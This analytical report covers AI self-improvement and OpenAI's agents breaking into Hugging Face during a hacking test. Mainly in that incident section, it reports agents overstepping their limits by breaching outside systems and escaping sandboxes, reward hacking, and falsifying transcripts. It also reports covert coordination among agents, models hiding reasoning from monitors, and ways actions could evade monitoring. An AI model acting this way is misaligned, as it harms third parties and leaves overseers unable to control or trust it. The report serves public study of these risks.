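
The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it has been well below 1 because the easier discoveries tend to come first. The part in brackets is the new loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help find better algorithms.

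In a hypothetical case, the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.8%. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the total is 0.8, so acceleration does not sustain itself. If models become better researchers, so that a 1% gain in capability raises the flow of improvements by 1.4%, the loop contributes 0.7 and the total is 1.1. Progress then accelerates even if nobody hires more researchers or buys more chips.

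The total can also fall again. AI agents may be good at running experiments but poor at choosing them, so a shortage of people with good judgement would slow progress. Shortages of computing power for experiments or data for training could slow it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth.

The speed of AI progress does not show whether that progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, perhaps because companies are spending more, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. In the same model, an industry whose companies share their improvements can cross the threshold even when no single company has. If that is right, evaluators who inspect one laboratory at a time could miss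 the change, which is a reason for evaluators in different companies and countries to share what they learn.

### What the measurements show

On 17 September, Anthropic published the most direct measure of AI's part in AI research. It graded its own research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" the work at the level just below full autonomy, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

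The measure behind this striking rise has weaknesses. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. It acknowledged the risks of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that 26% of the work once took 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the remaining work could raise that figure, while time spent checking its mistakes would lower it.

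The same disclosures support Amodei's worry about human oversight, because they show that people rely largely on software to choose what they review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions. Software checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious cases, or roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000.

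However, safety work may be speeding up too. In one week in July, it used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. If AI agents can design better tests that people can trust, the human bottleneck will be less severe than Amodei suggests.

Evidence that research as a whole has accelerated is weaker. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress, but its internal evidence on such questions can be thin. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* points out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests.

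Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. These gains compound. With the index rising 14 points a year, 9% a point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and 15% would make it about 7 times as productive. They call their calculation rough and say that the gain per point has been increasing lately, so they do not rule out crossing this threshold in the near future.

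*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, considers what would happen if AI took over AI research entirely. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. The paper argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side.

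Its most dramatic figure, in Dong Jing's account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if full automation arrived and returns to research effort stayed similar to past ones. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. These returns compare how much extra effort speeds up progress with how quickly progress becomes harder. If they are above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9.

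This is compatible with the answer from Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. The five-week figure assumes that AI can do all of the research and that computing power does not become the limit, and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos*.

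Nothing since then has settled the question. In October, the investor Ben Horowitz said that four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement but might be able to soon. The evidence so far is a stronger reason to prepare for a self-sustaining acceleration than to conclude that one has begun.

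### From an essay to a speed limit

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety conditions that companies would have to meet before advancing. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model may help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself that exempts safety work.

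Making developers wait a fixed period before using a new model to work on the next one would have little effect while each generation takes many months to build, but it would start to matter if AI shortened that time to weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, however quickly models could be built, while a wait of 14 days would allow up to 26. The rule would not limit how much each generation improves, and researchers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

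Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that estimate is right, the United States could use the law to slow its companies for a few months without losing its lead, but the one- or two-year delay Amodei originally hoped for would probably require China to slow down as well.

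The first step has proved hard to carry out. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Competing states would have at least as much information to protect from foreign inspectors.

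### Does the warning serve the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for frontier laboratories would favor firms that can afford large legal teams and would help them shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already doubted Anthropic's sincerity when it raised the idea of a pause in June. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

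Anthropic has interests at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top. Audits and risk reports also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

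But some of Amodei's proposals would be odd for a company that only wanted protection. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company that makes video tools would be unaffected unless it trained one. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Incumbents that write their own rules usually ask for the opposite. The delay in training is also a disadvantage, since Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

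People's motives for giving a warning are also poor evidence of whether it is true. Le Pogam and Horowitz have money in AI too, so comparing the interests on each side cannot settle the dispute. Hinton and Bengio share the concern and do not work for the leading laboratories. The charge of self-interest is more useful in designing the rules: how large a company must be before they apply, who appoints the regulator, and whether a newcomer can pass the tests at a reasonable cost.

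It is also a reason not to rely on the companies' own account of their progress. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could publish, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to require similar reports and to place auditors inside the companies. They also want verification tools ready before any international agreement needs them. With those figures, an official who distrusts Amodei could check his claim about acceleration without deciding whether he is sincere.

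## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole operation. The company did not know whose system it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack, said the agents were its own.

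### What the agents were after

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, because it is hard to measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with safeguards on, and a research model that it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible.

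The main outside account is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

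The agents were trying to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check whether they had found them in the intended way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

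Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means that a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. It can happen without any intent to do harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

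It is less clear that the agents were simply obeying the goal they had been given, as Social Europe argued. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in, although the investigators found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated because the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused. Pursuing a goal is not always obedience, since a student who breaks into the examiner's office to pass an exam is still breaking the rules. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group, which is hard to explain as loyalty to the assigned goal.

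The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They also obtained a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The agents could have done much more damage with that access.

### Who noticed, and when

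OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
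- **5 July:** Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took the service offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and was about agents that were by then breaking into its research systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that its agents had collected. It connected its agents to the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. In *Now we have a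 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is more troubling for anyone who hopes better detection will be enough, because on 27 June the monitoring worked and people decided to let the test continue.

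### Which controls failed

Training was the first layer to fail. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents, which is useful in a commercial product, but had not reliably taught it to stop when a task was impossible.

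Containment failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that the closed environment relied on. OpenAI repaired one set of weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found others within days.

OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company also found that the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

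These findings support the milder of the UN Panel's two interpretations, that people overlooked precautions they already had. But OpenAI produced the figures itself, and its estimate for the monitor uses the version in use in August, after the company had studied the attack, so that version should do well on it.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when there are so many agents. Suppose the extra protections cut the share of agents that attack infrastructure from one in ten to one in a thousand. Among 20,000 agents, that would still leave 20 attackers. Even one could matter, since the July message board began with one agent's request for help.

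Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The changes could still mislead a person reading the transcript.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly ordinary security lessons from the attack, such as isolating whatever runs code, limiting what each account may do, and replacing login credentials often. It describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its methods. This is fair advice for a company defending itself, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to know why a model in training learned to attack other people's computers.

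Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and the later break-in at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which it expects could take weeks or months.

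### Other breaches in 2026

After the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and entered real organisations' systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. A Reuters report carried by CTech dates the incidents back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, so at least one had gone unreported for about three months.

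Australia waited almost as long to be notified. In June, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in late September. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not consider those incidents breaches, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

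Outsiders discovered other cases. On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found messages from OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as evidence that the company had known about the activity, though it had apparently chosen not to disclose it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) described traces on a dozen more sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents had edited nearly 30 times between May and July.

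OpenAI began disclosing more in September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents in which models covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. It also reports a new internal process for raising such problems. Sam Altman said the company had not been as fast as it would have liked because it had to understand enormous activity logs and work with affected organisations. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

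Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total needs caution because it includes failed attempts and tests that deliberately provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Companies also run their models hundreds of thousands of times, so even a low rate produces a large count. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, but that count would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in an office.

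### Pauses, and a second escape

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

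On 20 September, another OpenAI model got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and training continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when it had taken days to notice its agents. But it still could not reliably stop a model it knew was misbehaving, which is the ability Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify.

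OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It resumed training after 11 days, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found new ways to get out of the sandboxes and onto the internet. The company says it closed these routes.

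On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

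OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

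These decisions show that companies sometimes stop without a law, even when they lose time and money by doing so. However, each company decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to start again. The September escape came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which suggests that at least one of those judgements was too optimistic.

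### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

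According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's main remedy, the monitoring that it says would have caught the July attack, may work less well on later models. Readers cannot check this claim, or tell how many employees share the sources' fears. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic pointed to its delays in training.

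Anthropic also told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. The attack also exposes a weakness in government reviews that happen only before release. In August the Trump administration discussed a framework under which companies would submit powerful new models 30 days before launch, according to Fortune (2026). A research model with no launch date would not trigger such a review.

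### Would international rules have helped?

The Hugging Face attack is a fairly weak argument for international rules, because both companies are based in the United States and one national law could cover them. The Medicare portal intrusion is a better argument. An American company's agents entered an Australian government system, and Australia learned of it nearly three months later. No agreement between states required anyone to warn it sooner. Even if existing law covers such an intrusion, a government cannot act until it knows about it.

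But a duty to report might not have shortened the wait by much. If a company took 80 days to discover an intrusion and then had 72 hours to warn the victim, the victim would hear by day 83, compared with day 84 in the Australian case. The exchange of incident information that Guterres asks for would therefore work much better if developers also had to monitor their agents closely. Each state could require its own companies to do so without waiting for other states.

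Critics of new international rules can point out that several of the breaches had ordinary causes, such as a misconfigured test environment, which engineers can fix without a treaty. But Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and by then the earliest was about three months old. This strengthens the case for sharing information about incidents, even those that are simple to fix.

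The critics can also point to how Hugging Face defended itself. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. An agreement that restricted powerful open-weight models could have deprived it of that tool. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

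But Hugging Face's AI defence began only after the agents had got in and taken credentials. Hugging Face also has engineers who can run a large model at short notice, and a teacher with a chemistry wiki presumably does not. Attackers can download the same open-weight models, and OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July. Restricting open-weight models would weaken some attackers and some defenders, and Hugging Face's success does not show which group would lose more.

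## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke by video. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had a faulty remote connection, according to Financial Express. Yoshua Bengio was the fourth briefer.

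The Security Council met on 23 September 2026 to discuss whether people could lose control of AI. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. A year earlier, Security Council Report (2025), a publication that follows the Council's work, had listed the risks of misusing AI among the main questions for members.

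### What the briefers wanted

Amodei called AI the most important security issue in the world. He warned of misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and of models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He thought both dangers were too serious to leave to economic or technology ministries. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years ago and now writes most of Anthropic's code. He said that if progress continued like this for one or two years, or maybe less, AI would amount to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

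His requests were modest given what he expects. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists four: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, shared tests for models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic alerta en ONU de riesgos de IA* (2026), he wanted verification to advance as fast as the technology and reporting to be mandatory.

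The weapons ban is a sensible place to start because hardly any government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so governments give up little by agreeing to it. But the ban deals only with misuse. A model could escape its developer's control without being used for biology, so addressing Amodei's other danger depends on the common tests. These are harder to agree on because they require companies to let outsiders examine their most valuable products.

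Amodei's forecast is also awkward for the UN, which took 21 months just to set up its scientific panel and publish a preliminary report. If he is right about the next two years, states may have time for a few narrow agreements but probably not a comprehensive one.

Altman was more concerned with who should make decisions about AI. He said the most important ones "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people should shape them, according to Arab News. He also said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

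Altman's argument supports the claim that companies cannot close the gap alone, and it does not depend on competition. Even a company with no rivals and excellent safeguards would be making choices for people who never gave it the authority. However, this is a better argument for government than for international agreement. It supports going beyond national law only because people in other countries cannot influence OpenAI through Congress, as Americans can.

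Altman also wanted international standards for measuring what models can do, assessing the risks, determining whether safeguards are sufficient and preserving human oversight, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, a detailed Chinese summary of the speech. Countries could use the standards to compare evidence and check compliance, and each government would decide how to write them into its own law. He asked for fast incident reports and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. He said the standards should not entrench existing companies and should work for both open and closed models.

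He made his strongest demand of his own industry, saying developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control it. He called the risk of catastrophe unacceptable whether someone puts it at 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

Nobody could meet this standard by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. That is feasible for ordinary mistakes, but nobody can stage a realistic catastrophe 3,000 times, and the results would be meaningless if the model could detect that it was being tested. The case for safety would have to come from an understanding of how the model works, which researchers do not yet have. A company that applied Altman's standard strictly would probably have to stop training its most capable models. Training of OpenAI's most capable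 models was paused when he spoke, and the company resumed it eight days later.

Bengio was much harder on the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said their agents had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. He complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. He acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had validated the evidence of how the agents behaved.

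He also told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent". This is true of attacks by agents, which had already happened. Extending the claim to the worst outcomes is his own judgement, and it goes further than the UN Panel he co-chairs, which gives no probability or timing for a severe loss of control.

Bengio asked for more than either executive. He wants governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train, and then that it is safe to deploy. This would reverse the burden of proof, because finding the danger is now largely left to outsiders. The proposal has much the same consequence as Altman's standard. Bengio says nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe, so a strict licensing body might have to refuse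 every application for a frontier system.

Insurance could work even if the regulator were weak. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to inspect the developer and can charge a careless company more. But this only works for losses an insurer could survive. No premium would cover the destruction of humanity, which Bengio described as one extreme possibility in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

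### France, Britain and Liberia

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He said the international community must regulate AI to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst, as it had to regulate nuclear technology.

The history of nuclear arms control is less encouraging than Barrot suggests. The UN set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan for international control. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968, by which time five states had tested bombs. Altman was right that rival countries have cooperated over a powerful new technology, but this took 22 years. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it.

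Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, took the companies at their word. He argued that governments cannot outsource their first duty, protecting their people, to private companies, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wants rigorous testing of frontier models and enough access for governments to assess what the companies are doing. He also wants stronger defences for infrastructure and banks, because people may misuse AI even if every model has been tested. A country can build those defences without anyone else's consent, and they help whether or not the gap between capabilities and safeguards is growing.

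Miliband wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to work towards a single set of global principles and standards. The group includes both the United States and China. It has no formal veto, but it works by consensus, so either country could block an agreement. Its declarations are not legally binding.

Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, told the Council that the cost of today's hesitation must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Financial Express reports no detailed proposal from him, but Liberia's situation is one of the better arguments for international rules. The United States can pass a law that binds OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberia, which is represented in the G20 only through the African Union, can regulate how people use AI at home but has little means of influencing how an American or Chinese company trains a model. It almost certainly cannot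 close the gap between AI models and safety controls alone, though the United States may be able to.

### Why careful companies might race anyway

Altman and Amodei both said they would slow down when safety required it. Both also asked for common standards. The usual argument for these is that a developer who is careful alone loses ground to competitors, which could happen even if no developer is reckless.

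Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to be careful or go fast. A higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, when both could have got 3 by being careful. Axios saw this prisoner's dilemma in the companies' position.

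If a regulator could impose a penalty greater than 1 for going fast, being careful would become the better choice in both columns. More trust would not help, because A would still prefer 4 to 3 even if it were certain that B would be careful.

The example assumes that a company that goes fast alone benefits fully from winning. Suppose instead that going fast might cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner, and that this risk lowers the payoff for going fast alone from 4 to 2.5. The risk would also lower the other payoffs where a company goes fast, but changing one number is enough to show the effect. If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, getting 3 instead of 2.5. If B goes fast, A still does better by going fast, getting 2 instead of 1. There are now two stable outcomes, both careful and both fast, because in each of them neither company gains by changing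 course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

How much trust is enough? Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful:

- Being careful gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.
- Going fast gives A an average of 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Being careful is better when *p* is more than two thirds, which is harder to reach with many competitors. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only about 59%, below that threshold. Doubt about one rival could therefore be enough to restart the race, so verification is very important in this version. Nobody has to punish a company for going fast if everyone can see that the others are being careful.

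Amodei's position mostly implies the prisoner's dilemma. He wants common limits backed by governments. "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Bengio's position implies the assurance game. He described "a race where everyone loses" and said it resulted from the companies' own choices. The companies claim they would slow down if they could, to which he said, "They can." But he added that nobody should count on them to do so. The licences and insurance he proposes would work in either game because they would make recklessness expensive.

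Which game the companies are in depends on how likely and how bad they think a disaster would be. Going fast alone stops being attractive when its average payoff falls below 3. If a disaster only wiped out the winner's gains, leaving it with 0, this would take a more than 25% chance of disaster. If a disaster were as bad as −100, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Amodei told the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Someone who believes this should find the second calculation closer to the truth, which makes it difficult to argue that racing is in a company's interest.

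Amodei could reply that the right-hand column still matters. If a rival will race anyway, holding back may not prevent the disaster, and it leaves the less careful company ahead. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a prediction about the rival, and each company can make the same prediction about the others.

Companies also choose again with each new model, which the table leaves out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that goes fast gains 1 now, then loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by going fast too. Caution can therefore be the better choice if the companies can observe each other and expect to keep competing. It is no longer the better choice if one lead could decide the whole competition, as some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

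### Anthropic's policy as a test

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a written set of rules for increasingly capable models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

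The prisoner's dilemma predicts this change. A company promised to be careful whatever its rivals did, then withdrew the promise when keeping it put it at a disadvantage. The exception for a large lead also fits, because a company that is far ahead can be careful without falling behind, which is the worst outcome. But an assurance game predicts the same change if the company does not trust its rivals. The policy is good evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises, but it does not show whether verification would be enough to restore them.

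The change also makes Amodei's promise to the Council harder to interpret. He said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure every technology it releases is safe, and he attached no condition about competitors. The promise and the change could be consistent if the promise covers what Anthropic releases, whereas the earlier pledge covered what it develops. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* also presents the promise as being about releases. If the promise is limited to releases, it would not cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release.

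In 2023 his colleague Jack Clark told the Council that companies like theirs, the few leading the AI race, could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Anthropic's change of policy since then is better evidence for this than Clark's statement was.

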